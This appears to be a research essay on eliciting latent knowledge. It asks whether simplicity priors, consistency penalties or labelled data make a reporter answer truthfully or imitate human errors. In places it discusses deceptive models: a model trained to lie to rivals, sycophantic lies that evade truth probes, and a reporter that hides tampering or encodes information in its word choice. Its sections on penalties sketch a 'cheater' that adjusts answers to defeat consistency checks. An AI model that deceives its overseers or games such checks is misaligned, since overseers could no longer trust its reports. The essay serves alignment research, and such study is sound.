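The two bit counts differ mostly because the human-imitating policy needs extra bits to describe its model of people in the Game of Life example, but not in the example about Alice.

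Christiano and colleagues think that some reuse is almost inevitable if the reporter and the predictor train together, but they set that case aside for two reasons. First, preventing reuse wouldn't solve the problem. If the reporter couldn't use the predictor's model of people, it could still build its own, and for a large enough predictor that would still be shorter than translating. A method that handles reporters that build their own model has to rely on something other than simplicity, and would probably handle those that reuse the predictor's too, because the two kinds of imitator otherwise behave much alike. The second reason is generality. A predictor might model only proteins or weather, and a reporter could still learn to imitate its human labellers.

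They also considered whether having people inside the predictor could favour the truthful reporter, for instance by making the predictor's world too rich for the counterexample to work. They were sceptical because both reporters account equally well for how people answer questions, so the comparison would still depend on the rest of the predictor.

This makes sense for research seeking a method that works in the worst case, but it leaves out the usual situation with language models. A model pretrained on text is largely a model of what people write, so it already computes something close to what a person would say, and a pointer to that should take few bits. But if the model also computes something close to whether a statement is true, the truthful policy needs only a pointer too, and 10,000 bits is far too high.

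### Is truth cheap to read out?

Researchers test this with probes, small classifiers that read a network's activations, the numbers it computes internally. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. The weights define a direction in activation space, and the sum measures how far a statement's activations lie along it. In 2023, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported that a single direction separated true statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France", from false ones, and that it also worked on other topics and sentence structures.

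Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, used similar statements, and their data allow a rough estimate of how many bits it takes to describe a truth direction. Their main model, Llama-3.1-8B, has 4,096 activations at each layer for each piece of text, so writing out a direction at two bits per weight takes about 8,200 bits, which is close to Christiano's figure for a full translation. But they fitted their simplest probe to 1,116 labelled statements, and the labels contain at most 1,116 bits. Anyone who already had the model, the statements and the fitting procedure could rebuild the probe from the labels alone, which take about as many bits as Christiano's pointer to human answers.

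Such a direction can also develop because it helps a model predict text. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) studies a one-layer model trained on short sequences containing two facts, which are either both correct or both random. If the first fact is correct, the second is easier to predict, so tracking whether the first is correct improves prediction. A truth direction appeared in this model even when it was trained only on correct sequences. However, "correct" here means matching the regular pairing in the data, so a misconception repeated in nearly every text would count as correct.

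Later work found that truth directions generalise less well than the early results suggested. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. A perfect probe gets 1, guessing gets 0.5, and a probe that ranks everything backwards gets 0. In the early layers, Poulis and colleagues' probe for simple city statements was nearly perfect on those statements but scored close to 0 when they added "not". The score recovered in the middle layers. For simple facts, asking the model to judge whether a statement was correct, instead of just showing it the statement, changed the direction almost completely.

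Probes did worse on harder statements. On statements about how many cities in a list of five are in Germany, a probe trained on that task scored 0.82, but one trained on lists of two scored only 0.57. Probes trained on sums with two operations scored below 0.65 on sums with three. Poulis and colleagues tested models with 2 to 9 billion parameters and read only the last piece of text in each statement, so larger models may do better. The information may also be present in a form that a linear probe can't read. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) adds that a probe trained on bare factual statements can perform poorly in a chat setting.

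Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) report the most relevant failure for human imitation in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They asked a model science questions, recorded its answers, then asked again with a note in which the user claimed expertise and preferred a different answer. They counted a switch to the user's answer as a sycophantic lie. Probes trained on five other kinds of truth, from definitions to ethics, worked well on one another but scored only about 0.55 on these lies. So probes that seemed to detect truth in general almost stopped working when the model told a person what that person already believed.

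Ying and colleagues don't rule out general truth directions, since a probe trained on all the kinds of data together, including the sycophantic lies, did well on all of them. But pushing the model's activations along a general direction made its answers slightly worse, while pushing along a direction specific to one kind of truth improved them. The general direction may therefore play no part in producing answers. The 2021 report's definition of knowledge requires that a feature help the model do its task, so reading such a direction would not be enough to show that the model knows the answer.

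Another problem is that people agree with true statements like "Paris is in France", so we can't tell whether a probe trained on such statements detects what is true or what people would accept as true. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) studies the same kind of ambiguity in a small game. The prompt gives a model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model should report it correctly to an ally and the opposite to a rival. With allies, the true bit and the expected answer always match, so a probe trained only on allies could be detecting either.

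Jayabahu trained a version of Gemma-2-9B, a small open model, until it lied to every rival in the test. A truth probe fitted on allies then scored 0.006 on rivals, meaning it tracked the expected answer almost perfectly. A probe fitted on both allies and rivals scored 1.000, so the true bit could still be read from the model. In another model, two probes that were fully accurate on allies scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same rival trials. The training data did not determine which kind of probe would result.

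The secret bit was in the prompt given to Jayabahu's model, so reading it back is easier than finding a belief that the model has worked out for itself. Even so, the result shows that a truth direction may take no more bits to describe than a direction for human opinion, and that labels won't select it unless some of them come from cases where truth and opinion differ. Jayabahu had labels for such cases, as did Ying and colleagues, but the owner of the SmartVault doesn't.

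### The answer depends on the language

All these counts assume some fixed language for writing descriptions. A program in one language can be longer or shorter in another, but there is a limit to the difference, which Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin found independently in the 1960s. To run a Python program on a machine that understands only LISP, we can put a Python interpreter written in LISP in front of it. The shortest LISP description of any string x is therefore at most

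K_LISP(x) ≤ K_Python(x) + c

where c is the length of the interpreter and doesn't depend on x. *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) gives this reading of the constant.

*Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) says that the constant may be large but is irrelevant for long enough strings. That is true for the complexity of a single long string, but it doesn't help us compare the two policies, because the difference in their description lengths is also a constant. If we added a million questions to the set, the programs in Christiano's illustration would still differ by 9,000 bits.

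The theorem guarantees that the order of the two policies stays the same in another language only if the interpreters in both directions total less than 9,000 bits (1,125 bytes), about the length of a long paragraph of plain text. With larger interpreters, the order may or may not change.

It is also easy to change which description is shorter by changing the language. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes how to add one very short command to an existing language that prints a chosen string. If that command produces the truthful answers, the truthful policy takes only a few bits to describe. A designer could do the same for the human answers.

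For a neural network, the reference language is the architecture, the starting weights and the training penalty. A policy is short in that language if a small change to the starting weights produces it. A pretrained model is like a programming language with a large library. The argument about Alice assumes that the library has a function for what people say, while the case for translation assumes that it doesn't. Research on truth directions is in effect a search for a function that returns what is true.

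### From the length of a program to the cost of its answers

Self-training as Qiu and colleagues describe it depends on answer code length, while everything above concerns program length. There is a prior under which the two nearly coincide. Suppose a computer runs a random program whose bits come from coin tosses. A particular program of length |p| then comes up with probability 2^(−|p|), and the probability of getting the string x is

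m(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|)

where the sum covers every program that prints x. No program in this scheme is the beginning of another, so the total probability never exceeds 1. Qiu and colleagues mention a prior of this kind, the Solomonoff prior, as the most famous one for penalising description length.

If some program of length L prints the answers, it alone contributes 2^(−L) to the sum, so the answers' code length under this prior is at most L bits. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sets out the coding theorem, which says that this code length equals the length of the shortest program that prints the answers, up to a constant.

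Programs that only give probabilities for answers obey a similar rule. *On the Existence and Convergence Computable Universal Priors* states that the universal prior M gives any string at least 2^(−K(ρ)) times the probability that a rule ρ gives it, up to a constant factor. Taking logarithms gives

−log₂ M(x) ≤ K(ρ) − log₂ ρ(x) + constant

This has the same form as the two-part code introduced at the start. A policy that fixes every answer has ρ(x) = 1, so the middle term is zero. If the world model's bits aren't counted for either policy, then by Christiano's numbers the human answers take at most about 1,000 bits to describe and the truthful answers at most about 10,000, regardless of the number of questions.

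The truthful answers can also take less than 10,000 bits to describe, because another program may print them. For a million yes-or-no questions, one such program is "say what people say, except on these questions", with a list of the questions people get wrong. Each exception adds about 20 bits, which is enough to pick out one question in a million. With 10 exceptions the truthful answers take at most about 1,200 bits, and with 100 about 3,000. Beyond roughly 450 exceptions, the 10,000-bit translation is shorter. The full 9,000-bit gap therefore appears only if people are wrong on roughly that many questions in the set. If they are wrong on only a few, the gap is small, and the shortest program for the truthful answers is a corrected copy of human opinion, whose corrections don't extend to questions outside the set.

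A pretrained model is not this universal prior, and for such a model the connection runs in only one direction. For any computable prior P, *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* gives the bound

K(x) ≤ −log₂ P(x) + K(P)

up to a constant. K(P) could run to billions of bits for a large language model, but it drops out if the model is part of the reference language. Answers that are cheap under the pretrained prior therefore always have a short program that uses the model. The reverse fails, as with the digits of π. The truthful policy could have a 1,000-bit pointer inside the model and still be expensive under the model's own probabilities.

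A model that came close to the universal prior might not close this gap either. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) proves that even when a predictor's average divergence from the universal mixture is at most a small number η, its worst-case error on a source whose shortest program is K bits long can grow roughly like η · 2^K. The average gives such a source a weight of only about 2^(−K), so a predictor can be badly wrong about it and still have a small average divergence. If K is 1,000 or 10,000, this allows almost any error. We therefore can't work out from program length how many bits a real language model needs to encode truthful or human answers, and have to measure this on the model itself.

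## Can a different penalty make truthful answering the cheaper option?

In Christiano's illustration, a plain preference for short programs favours human imitation by 9,000 bits. Several proposals change the penalty to try to reverse this. Most change how program length is counted, or penalise the reporter for its running time or for what it reads. One penalises inconsistent answers, so it closely resembles coherence optimization.

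### Making the translation pay for itself

Christiano's first idea was to describe the translation and then use it to shorten the description of the people in the world model. Those people mostly use words correctly, so the penalty would not have to count the meanings of words twice.

His proposed model has two output heads on top of one world model. One head gives the truthful answer and the other predicts the human answer. The first stage of the description specifies both heads and half of the world model, but nothing about how people answer questions. The second stage specifies the rest of the world model, including the people, and allows only versions in which the two heads agree on a set of training questions.

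This rule saves bits because it leaves fewer options. If only one option in eight passes a known test, picking from those that pass takes 3 fewer bits. Christiano assumed that only one in 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible models of people uses language correctly, so agreement saves 10,000 bits. The first stage takes N/2 + 11,000 bits and the second takes N/2 − 10,000, for a total of N + 1,000.

That only makes truthful answering tie with human imitation. Christiano didn't think the method could do better, because a program can always make the heads agree by copying one into the other, so agreement can't save more bits than the translation takes. It may save fewer. If one in 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ possible models of people used language correctly, truthful answering would still take 4,000 more bits than imitation.

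To break the tie, Christiano added a second way of labelling. In the simple process, a person at the scene answers the question. In the complex process, people collect camera footage, computer records and many witnesses' answers, and work out the answer with help from AI systems. A small training set contains only questions that the simple process gets right. A large set adds some questions where the complex process has found a mistake in the simple one's answer. The heads must agree on the small set, and the first head must also reproduce the labels in the large set.

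Christiano supposed that a truthful head takes 10,000 bits, an imitator of the simple process 1,000, and an imitator of the complex process 2,000. An imitator of the simple process can't be the first head because it gets some of the large set wrong. That leaves these pairs:

| First head | Second head | Total bits |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful | Imitates the simple process | N + 1,000 |
| Truthful | Imitates the complex process | N + 2,000 |
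| Truthful | Truthful | N + 10,000 |
| Imitates the complex process | Truthful | N + 2,000 |
| Imitates the complex process | Imitates the complex process | N + 2,000 |
| Imitates the complex process | Imitates the simple process | At least N + 2,000, minus what agreement saves |

The shortest pair has a truthful first head, as intended, unless agreement saves more than 1,000 bits in the last row. Christiano expected agreement to save less than that because the two processes usually give the same answer, but he called the whole set of assumptions "somewhat-heroic".

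Labelling errors can also cancel this margin. If the complex process makes a mistake, the label counts against a truthful head but not against an imitator of that process. At the 20 bits per exception used earlier, about 50 such mistakes are enough. Christiano therefore suggested training on comparisons between two answers, and only where people are confident that one is better.

### Other ways to use the agreement rule

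In 2021, Evan Hubinger, who had worked on the proposal with Christiano, went through its weaknesses in *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*. He first considered whether the proposal needs a special prior at all, since a world model that includes people already contains a lot of information about language that a translation could reuse. He thought such reuse plausible but gave two ways it could fail. If the world model represents people as networks of neurons, it may contain no easily readable word meanings. If it represents human reasoning at a higher level, it includes human biases, and the shortest way to reuse it copies the mistakes too, so the supposedly truthful head behaves like the imitator.

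Another problem with the two-headed model is that a program can use the second stage's test for something other than agreement. For example, it can drop the truthful head and require the world model to be logically consistent, which also saves bits. A truthful program can add the same requirement, but the savings may overlap. Suppose consistency already determines 3,000 bits' worth of language. Agreement then saves only 7,000 more bits, and truthful answering falls 3,000 bits behind. Hubinger suggested applying the tests in rounds, starting with consistency, so that the translation's description could get shorter too. He didn't know whether this would be enough.

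A program can also require that one part of every training input be predictable from the rest. The test then carries so much information about the data that agreement may save almost nothing. Hubinger proposed fixing this by testing agreement on all possible inputs instead of the training set. But people would be wrong about many of those, so the test has to skip questions that people can't understand. This creates a loophole he called "rocks for brains", in which the people in the world model understand nothing, so the test skips every question and the heads pass. He considered the first problem essentially fatal to the original proposal and the loophole essentially fatal to the repaired one. A possible solution is to test agreement only on basic facts, if someone can specify which facts are basic without using a model of people.

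Two smaller problems have partial fixes. The first is that a program can save bits by changing its model of people so that they never do anything complicated, such as choosing to live for a million years. Hubinger found a version of the procedure that makes this harder by about a factor of two. The second is that deciding which bits belong to which stage also takes bits. For this, he suggested networks in which either part can grow with a penalty proportional to its size.

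### Penalties on time and on what the reporter reads

Christiano and colleagues considered penalties that apply directly to the reporter, including one on computation time. A human simulator has to work through a person's inferences from the footage, even for a single question. The direct translator only has to look up the result of inference the predictor has already done.

But looking up the answer can be slow. If the predictor has 10 trillion parts and the diamond's location depends on many of them, reading the location may take longer than simulating a person. Truthful answering stays faster only if training includes questions whose answers take a lot of work to infer from the footage but little to read from the predictor. Difficult questions alone aren't enough, because neither reporter could decode a strongly encrypted message on the screen. Christiano and colleagues couldn't rule out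 a dataset with suitable questions, and they found this counterexample more hopeful than their earlier ones.

Another penalty charges the reporter for all the computation the predictor needs to produce the values the reporter reads. Suppose a robber steals the diamond behind a fake screen, and the screen rips an hour later. The predictor computes the theft before the rip. The direct translator can answer from the values for the theft, but the human simulator also needs the later values that determine whether the footage will reveal it, so its penalty is larger.

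The order can also be reversed. A careful robber first disables the camera so that nobody will ever notice a theft, and only then decides whether to steal the diamond. What people will believe is therefore certain before it is certain whether the diamond will be stolen. A reporter can save time by answering "safe" as soon as it finds that the diamond will be safe *or* that people will think so. If this shortcut ever helps in training, the reporter may learn it.

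Christiano and colleagues also considered penalising reporters that work with many different predictors. A direct translator depends on details of one particular predictor, such as whether its 38th and 187th values are equal, and produces nonsense if those details change. A human simulator needs only the footage and the actions, so it works with almost any predictor. The reasoning is the same as for the two-headed model. A translation into human terms also carries information about the predictor, so the bits used to describe the translation can also help describe the predictor.

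But a human simulator can add a check. It stores a description of the expected predictor, compares one randomly chosen detail of the actual predictor with it before each answer, and outputs nonsense if they don't match. It then works with only one predictor, like the translator. The check is short if the predictor has a short description, as in the Game of Life. Christiano and colleagues left open whether it could be short in a world like ours, whose starting conditions include people.

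### The prize proposals

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center, which published the 2021 report, offered prizes for new ideas. According to its *ELK prize results*, it received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions, worth $274,000 in total. It gave prizes to proposals that survived the counterexamples it had already published, then described new counterexamples to them.

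One idea, which received only honourable mentions, was to reward reporters whose answers vary. If two scenes produce the same footage but the diamond is safe in only one, only the direct translator's answers differ. But a reporter can also vary its answers by using the predictor's internal state as a random seed. If a person who saw the footage would be 90% sure that the diamond is safe, the reporter can answer "safe" for nine in ten internal states and "stolen" for the rest, regardless of what happened to the diamond. This takes little more computation than ordinary human simulation.

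A stronger version rewards answers that help a second AI with a task such as guessing the predictor's internal state. Random answers don't help, but a reporter can still help by encoding information in its choice of words, or in its answers to questions that people can't check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. Strict answer formats and consistency checks make this harder, but they can still fail in cases of tampering, where the footage leaves many details open.

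Another proposal penalises answers that change abruptly when the predictor's internal state changes only slightly. In a series of robberies, for example, a fake screen might go up in one second, then half a second, then a quarter, until it is too fast for the camera. The human simulator's answer changes abruptly at that point, although the robbery has barely changed. The weakness is that a small change in the predictor's internal state can correspond to a large change in the world. If the predictor stores its beliefs as sentences, inserting "not" is a tiny edit that reverses the meaning.

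Some proposals compress the predictor's state to only what the reporter needs to answer questions, in the hope of discarding the details that show what a person would see. But human simulation can also produce a very short code, by working out how likely a person would consider each possible set of answers and giving the likely ones short codes. This uses minimum description length efficiently, and it copies human errors. The Alignment Research Center wasn't sure that anyone could produce such a code with little enough computation.

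The last of these ideas is to train a series of reporters for gradually stronger predictors, and to penalise only the difference between one reporter and the next. Early predictors may be simple enough that direct translation is the shortest option. After that, small updates to the translator might always be shorter than a switch to human simulation. This fails if a predictor develops a second way of modelling the world. Even if the predictor hardly uses it at first, the translator needs a new set of translation rules for it, and a human simulator for that part may be shorter. Whether the reporter answers truthfully about a fact would then depend on how the predictor stores it.

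### Penalising inconsistency

Every penalty so far applies to the reporter's program or to how the program handles a single scene. Christiano and colleagues also proposed comparing the reporter's answers across scenes. Suppose two scenes involve nearly the same actions, but tampering is obvious in one and invisible in the other. A reporter that mentions tampering only in the obvious case is probably describing what people can see.

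Statistics can reveal less obvious cases. Suppose the robber usually succeeds in plain view, but in a small share of scenes the SmartVault stops the robbery, and in others it tampers with the camera so that the diamond looks safe. In some scenes, the SmartVault repeatedly accesses a certain location in memory. The predictor has learned that this often corrupts the camera, so for these scenes it gives tampering a probability of 49% and a successful defence 1%. People notice the memory access but don't understand it, and give each event 1%.

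The diamond looks safe in about half of these scenes. A person who sees this concludes that there was either tampering or a successful defence, and considers them equally likely. The human simulator therefore reports each in about 25% of scenes, but both together in less than 1%, compared with about 6% if the two were independent. The direct translator reports tampering in 49% of scenes, a defence in 1% and both in 0.5%, as expected if they were independent. A penalty on negative correlation between the two reports therefore favours the direct translator.

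It may also be hard to avoid the penalty by cheating. If the checks compare randomly chosen scenes, a dishonest reporter has no information about which of its other answers the current one must fit. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the result in complexity theory that a weak examiner can verify far more by questioning several parties who can't communicate than by questioning one, because their answers have to be consistent with one another. Telling the truth might then take the least computation.

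Requiring several reporters to agree on the same question is a much weaker test. The Alignment Research Center points out that if training favours human simulators, they will also agree with one another, so a vote would reward them. The consistency check therefore has to compare answers to different questions.

Christiano and colleagues nevertheless expect that a reporter could cheat by learning to look consistent. They argue first that some cheating strategy probably always exists, because otherwise consistency alone would determine the truth. In practice, several consistent stories usually fit the evidence, and people choose between them using other principles, such as a preference for simple models that have worked before. Second, they argue that cheating may incur only a small penalty, because the difficulty of passing the checks depends mostly on what people believe and not on the size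 of the predictor.

Christiano and colleagues sketch a cheater for the memory example. It starts from the human simulator's answers, finds events that these answers would make suspiciously correlated, and changes some answers to push the correlation the other way. The right direction depends on where people's expectations are wrong. A model slightly better than a person may be enough to work this out, even though it seems to require running the whole predictor many times. If the human model has size 1, the better model size 2 and the predictor size 10¹², then 100 runs of the better model take 5 billion times less computation than one run of the predictor. Christiano and colleagues call their argument "very far from watertight", and they didn't describe the checks and the cheater in enough detail to confirm that the cheater would pass the checks.

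### Does joint plausibility amount to truth?

Qiu and colleagues, who equate joint plausibility with truthfulness, take the opposite view. They accept that a deceiver can make each answer plausible by itself, but argue that the answers won't fit together. For example, a deceiver making a false mathematical argument has to avoid true statements that would expose it. Each step may look fine, but the argument fits badly with correct work on related problems.

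Qiu and colleagues tested groups of about five related problems from HARDMath, a set of difficult applied mathematics questions. They had GPT-5 write honest solutions and also solutions that were "incorrect but convincing". When a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, scored the solutions separately, it gave the deceptive ones higher probability. The researchers then measured how much more probable the solutions in a group became when the model scored them together, and this gain was larger for the honest ones. So a weak model can get useful information from comparing answers, even when the mathematics is far too hard for it.

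Coherence optimization maximises the sum of the separate log-probabilities plus the gain, not the gain alone. The separate log-probabilities favoured the deceptive solutions and the gain favoured the honest ones, so the result doesn't show which group was more coherent overall. The deceptive solutions also came from a prompt, not from training against the coherence score, and Qiu and colleagues say it is unclear whether the signal would detect natural or trained deception.

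The memory example shows how much depends on the prior. Suppose each reporter's answers about tampering and defence follow the frequencies above, and a prior that knows only about the memory access has to encode them. The average answer code lengths are:

| Prior | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the predictor | 1.08 bits per scene | 2.65 bits per scene |
| Matches what people would say | 1.53 bits per scene | 1.52 bits per scene |

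The direct translator gains about 15,700 bits over 10,000 scenes under the predictor's probabilities, but loses about 160 bits under a prior that models what people say. The answers and their correlations are the same in both cases. Asking more questions favors the true answers under the first prior and the human answers under the second.

Qiu and colleagues use this dependence. They suggest replacing the pretrained model with a model of what people find easy to understand to get readable answers, or with a model trained for safety to get good behaviour. But if joint plausibility produces readable answers under one prior and well-behaved answers under another, it can't be equivalent to truth in general. At most it is equivalent to truth under a prior that gives true answers the highest joint probability.

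This also narrows the disagreement. Christiano and colleagues say that consistency must be combined with some preference among consistent stories, and Qiu and colleagues' prior supplies one. To support their claim, Qiu and colleagues must show that a pretrained model gives the whole set of true answers a higher probability than any rival set, including the answers people would give. A direct test would take questions that people often get wrong and compare the total coherence of the correct answers with that of the popular ones as the number of questions grows. A second test would train a deceptive model to maximise coherence and see whether it became truthful.

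Against a particular check, Christiano and colleagues would have to produce a working cheater and show that it gets a lower penalty than direct translation. Against coherence optimization, they would only need a false set of answers that is more probable than the true one and that the search could find. The answers people would give are an obvious candidate. Coherence counts the bits in the answers but not the time taken to produce them, so the hope that cheating would require too much computation no longer applies in the same way.

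At the time, Christiano and colleagues were most interested in examining why a reporter's answers are consistent. People expect a diamond that is in the room at minute 10 to be there at minute 11. The direct translator's answers match this expectation because the predictor links the two facts, perhaps through a strong connection between two artificial neurons. The human simulator's answers match it because the simulator searches for a story that people would find consistent. Christiano and colleagues had no precise definition of such a reason for consistency. Calculating a penalty based on these reasons would also require examining the network's computation, whereas coherence can be calculated from the answers alone.

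## If simplicity-based learning converges, what does it converge to?

A preference for short descriptions gives one policy a fixed head start, such as the 9,000 bits in Christiano's illustration. Labels from outside the model can overcome any head start, because every label that a policy fails to predict adds bits to its total. Several theorems show that as labels accumulate, learning by short descriptions converges to matching whatever produced them, whether or not the labels are true.

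### A limit on the number of mistakes

Suppose a learner uses the universal prior to predict yes-or-no labels and sees each label after predicting it. If a program of length L prints the labels, this prior gives them a probability of at least 2^(−L). Whenever the learner guesses wrong, it had given the actual label a probability of at most 1/2, so each mistake at least halves the probability of the labels so far. That probability can't fall below 2^(−L), so the learner makes at most L mistakes, however many labels it predicts. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a slightly looser limit of about 1.4L.

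If we use Christiano's numbers and leave out the world model's bits, a learner trained on human labels makes at most 1,000 mistakes, and one trained on correct labels makes at most 10,000. But a mistake here is any answer that differs from the label. If a fake image fools the labeller into thinking the diamond is still there, and the learner correctly answers that it is gone, that answer counts as a mistake.

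Solomonoff, in *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction* (2008), proved a version for questions and answers in which the source may be partly random:

E Σ (P − μ)² < k ln 2

μ is the probability that the source gives to each possible symbol of an answer, P is the learner's probability for the same symbol, and k is the length in bits of the shortest description of the source. The sum covers all symbols of all answers, and E is the average over the answers the source might give. If k is 1,000, the total is below 693, which averages less than 0.0007 per answer over a million answers.

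The theorem assumes that some program with random inputs could produce the answers, and that the source's answer to one question doesn't depend on its earlier answers. It doesn't require the questions to be a random sample or the source to be accurate. A person with stable misconceptions meets these conditions just as an encyclopedia does. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls the assumption of a computable source very weak. The assumption excludes so few sources that the theorem gives no reason to expect convergence to truth rather than opinion.

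In the treatise's example, a learner that has observed only black ravens becomes practically certain that it will never observe one of another colour. If its observations are people's reports, it becomes certain only that nobody will *report* one. The reports show whether such ravens exist only if people would notice and report them.

### The index of resolvability

No algorithm can compute the universal prior, so practical methods search a more limited list of hypotheses. Barron and Cover (1991), in *Minimum complexity density estimation*, studied learners that choose the hypothesis with the shortest two-part description. Let p be the distribution that produces the data, q a hypothesis on the list, L(q) its length in bits and n the number of independent samples. Their index of resolvability, in the form that Barron and Cover gave in a later correction, is

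Rₙ(p) = min over q of [L(q)/n + D(p‖q)]

D(p‖q) is the KL divergence between p and q, in bits per sample. The first term divides the hypothesis's description length by the number of samples, n, so it shrinks as n grows, but the second term doesn't. With enough data, a hypothesis can score well only if it predicts the source almost perfectly. Barron and Cover proved that the index bounds how fast the learner's choice approaches p. Grünwald describes the same tendency in terms of codes, with a two-part code behaving more like the available code that compresses the data most as the data grows.

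This guarantee depends on how heavily the learner penalises long hypotheses. Zhang (2006), in *From ε-entropy to KL-entropy*, gives an example in which ordinary MDL keeps choosing wrongly even though the correct hypothesis is on the list and takes only 2 bits. The source picks evenly from a huge number of items. The list also contains 2ⁿ wrong hypotheses of about n + 0.4 bits each, and each allows only a random half of the items. If all n samples fall in a wrong hypothesis's half, that hypothesis encodes each sample with one bit less. This saves n bits, so its total description is about 1.6 bits shorter than the correct hypothesis's.

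Any one wrong hypothesis has only about a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of such luck, but there are 2ⁿ of them, so the learner chooses a wrong one at least 39% of the time, however large n is. Counting the hypothesis's bits twice solves this problem once there are at least four samples, and Zhang proves a general bound for penalties heavier than the ordinary one. Ordinary MDL also usually works if the prior decreases fast enough along the list.

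Similar theory now exists for neural networks. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) proves a result about two-part codes for a class of models that includes them, but it assumes that the samples are independent and come from a distribution the model can represent. Learning can fail in other ways when no available hypothesis is exactly right. A better theorem might prove faster or more certain convergence, but it wouldn't change what the learner converges to.

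Jorma Rissanen, who developed MDL, writes in the foreword to Grünwald's *The Minimum Description Length Principle* (2007) that the aim is to find a good explanation of the data. He didn't regard MDL as a search for a true mechanism. If the data are human labels, a good explanation covers why people gave those labels, including the wrong ones.

### How many flawed labels does it take?

To see how quickly labels can outweigh a policy's advantage in simplicity, suppose the truthful policy takes 1,000 bits and the human-imitating policy takes 10,000, the reverse of the 9,000-bit gap in Christiano's illustration. People label randomly chosen yes-or-no questions and get 1% of them wrong. The two-part code, which *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) applies to labelled questions, adds the bits needed to encode the labels to the bits needed to describe the policy.

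Suppose the human-imitating policy predicts every label exactly, including the errors. Its total then stays at 10,000 bits. The truthful policy has to encode the exceptions. If it gives the true answer a probability of 99% and the other answer 1%, a correct label takes 0.0145 bits and a wrong one takes 6.64. The average is

0.99 × 0.0145 + 0.01 × 6.64 ≈ 0.081 bits per label

At that rate, the truthful policy loses its 9,000-bit lead after about 111,000 labels, of which about 1,100 are wrong. Chance variation in the number of errors can move the tie by a few thousand labels. After 1,000 labels beyond the tie, human imitation is about 80 bits ahead, which makes it about 2⁸⁰ times as probable.

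The tie comes sooner when people make errors more often. It comes after about 19,000 labels if people get 10% of them wrong, and after about 789,000 if they get 0.1% wrong. These numbers, like Christiano's, are only illustrative.

The same arithmetic favours the truthful policy if someone verifies every label. Suppose the human-imitating policy starts out 9,000 bits shorter, as in Christiano's original numbers, and people would get 1% of the questions wrong. The human-imitating policy now has to encode those exceptions, so the truthful policy becomes shorter after about 111,000 verified labels. Fewer labels are needed if the questions are chosen so that people get more of them wrong. If people would be wrong on half of them, each label adds a full bit to the length of the human-imitating policy, and 9,000 labels are enough. Choosing only questions that people get wrong would be a bad idea,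 because "the opposite of what people say" would then predict every label and is also a short rule.

With human labels, the model may start copying errors long before the tie. A third policy could answer truthfully except about one popular misconception. Suppose this exception takes 60 bits to describe and saves about 6.6 bits each time the misconception comes up. The savings would then offset the 60 bits after about nine occurrences, or about 9,000 labels if the misconception affects one label in 1,000. The learner would adopt common errors before rare ones, and at every stage most of its answers would still be true.

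### Can a strong enough preference for truth prevent this?

Christiano argued in 2021 that if people keep collecting labels, sometimes make mistakes and do nothing to correct for them, training ends at the human-imitating policy however good the learner's inductive bias (its preference among hypotheses before it sees any data). The calculation gives the same result for any preference worth a fixed number of bits. If the truthful policy starts a million bits ahead, the human-imitating policy still ties with it after about 12 million labels.

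One way to escape the argument is to give human imitation a prior probability of exactly zero. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* points out that no evidence can raise a probability of zero. But someone would have to identify every program that imitates people, including those that do so only on some topics.

The learner could also increase the weight of the length penalty as labels accumulate. If the weight grows by 1 for every 100,000 labels, a 9,000-bit lead is always worth 0.09 bits per label. That exceeds the 0.081 bits per label that the exceptions take, so the truthful policy stays ahead forever. But the learner would also reject any other improvement that adds 9,000 bits of length and saves less than 0.09 bits per label, even if it made the learner's picture of the world more accurate. The theorems guarantee convergence because the penalty matters less as data accumulate,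 so their guarantee doesn't cover this learner.

### Errors that are hard to predict

The figure of 111,000 assumes that the human-imitating policy can predict exactly when people will be wrong. *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* likewise attributes the advantage of imitation to *predictable* errors in the training data. If the policy can predict errors only partly, it also needs bits to encode them, so it takes more labels to tie with the truthful policy. In each row below, people get 1% of labels wrong and the truthful policy starts 9,000 bits ahead.

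| Where the errors occur | Bits that imitation saves per label | Labels until the tie |
|---|---|---|
| Always on the same identifiable 1% of questions | 0.081 | 111,000 |
| Half the time on an identifiable 2% of questions | 0.061 | 148,000 |
| One time in ten on an identifiable 10% of questions | 0.034 | 266,000 |
| At random on any question | 0 | No tie |

Better predictions may also need a longer program. If predicting the errors in the first row took another 50,000 bits of code to model psychology, the tie would come after about 730,000 labels.

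In the last row the errors are slips, such as pressing the wrong key, so the best description of the labels is "the true answer, with a 1% chance of a slip". Learning still converges to the labeller, but a model that gives the labeller's most probable answer tells the truth every time. The same is true in the third row, where people answer even the difficult questions correctly nine times out of ten. Converging to the labeller produces false answers on questions where most of the labels are wrong. Collecting several labels per question removes slips but doesn't help with misconceptions that most labellers share.

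### Questions that nobody labels

In the SmartVault, the two policies agree on every labelled scene, so more labels of this kind never close the gap in length. Solomonoff's theorem does not help, because it allows the questions to change but needs correct labels to keep arriving. Solomonoff considers a learner that answers many algebra questions well and then suddenly gets questions about linguistics. Its errors increase, which the theorem allows because a source that can answer both kinds of question has a longer description, so k is larger. The learner then recovers as it receives labels for the new questions. When the scenes change from clear to tampered, the owner has no correct labels to provide. The theorem's limit on the number of mistakes then no longer applies, and a reporter that is wrong about the first hidden theft can be wrong about every later one in the same way.

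### Why a model's own answers don't count as evidence

Self-training without labels removes the outside source. If a model samples its own answers and treats them as data, the source μ in Solomonoff's formula is the model itself. P and μ are equal before training starts, so the total error is zero. The theorem holds whether or not the answers are true.

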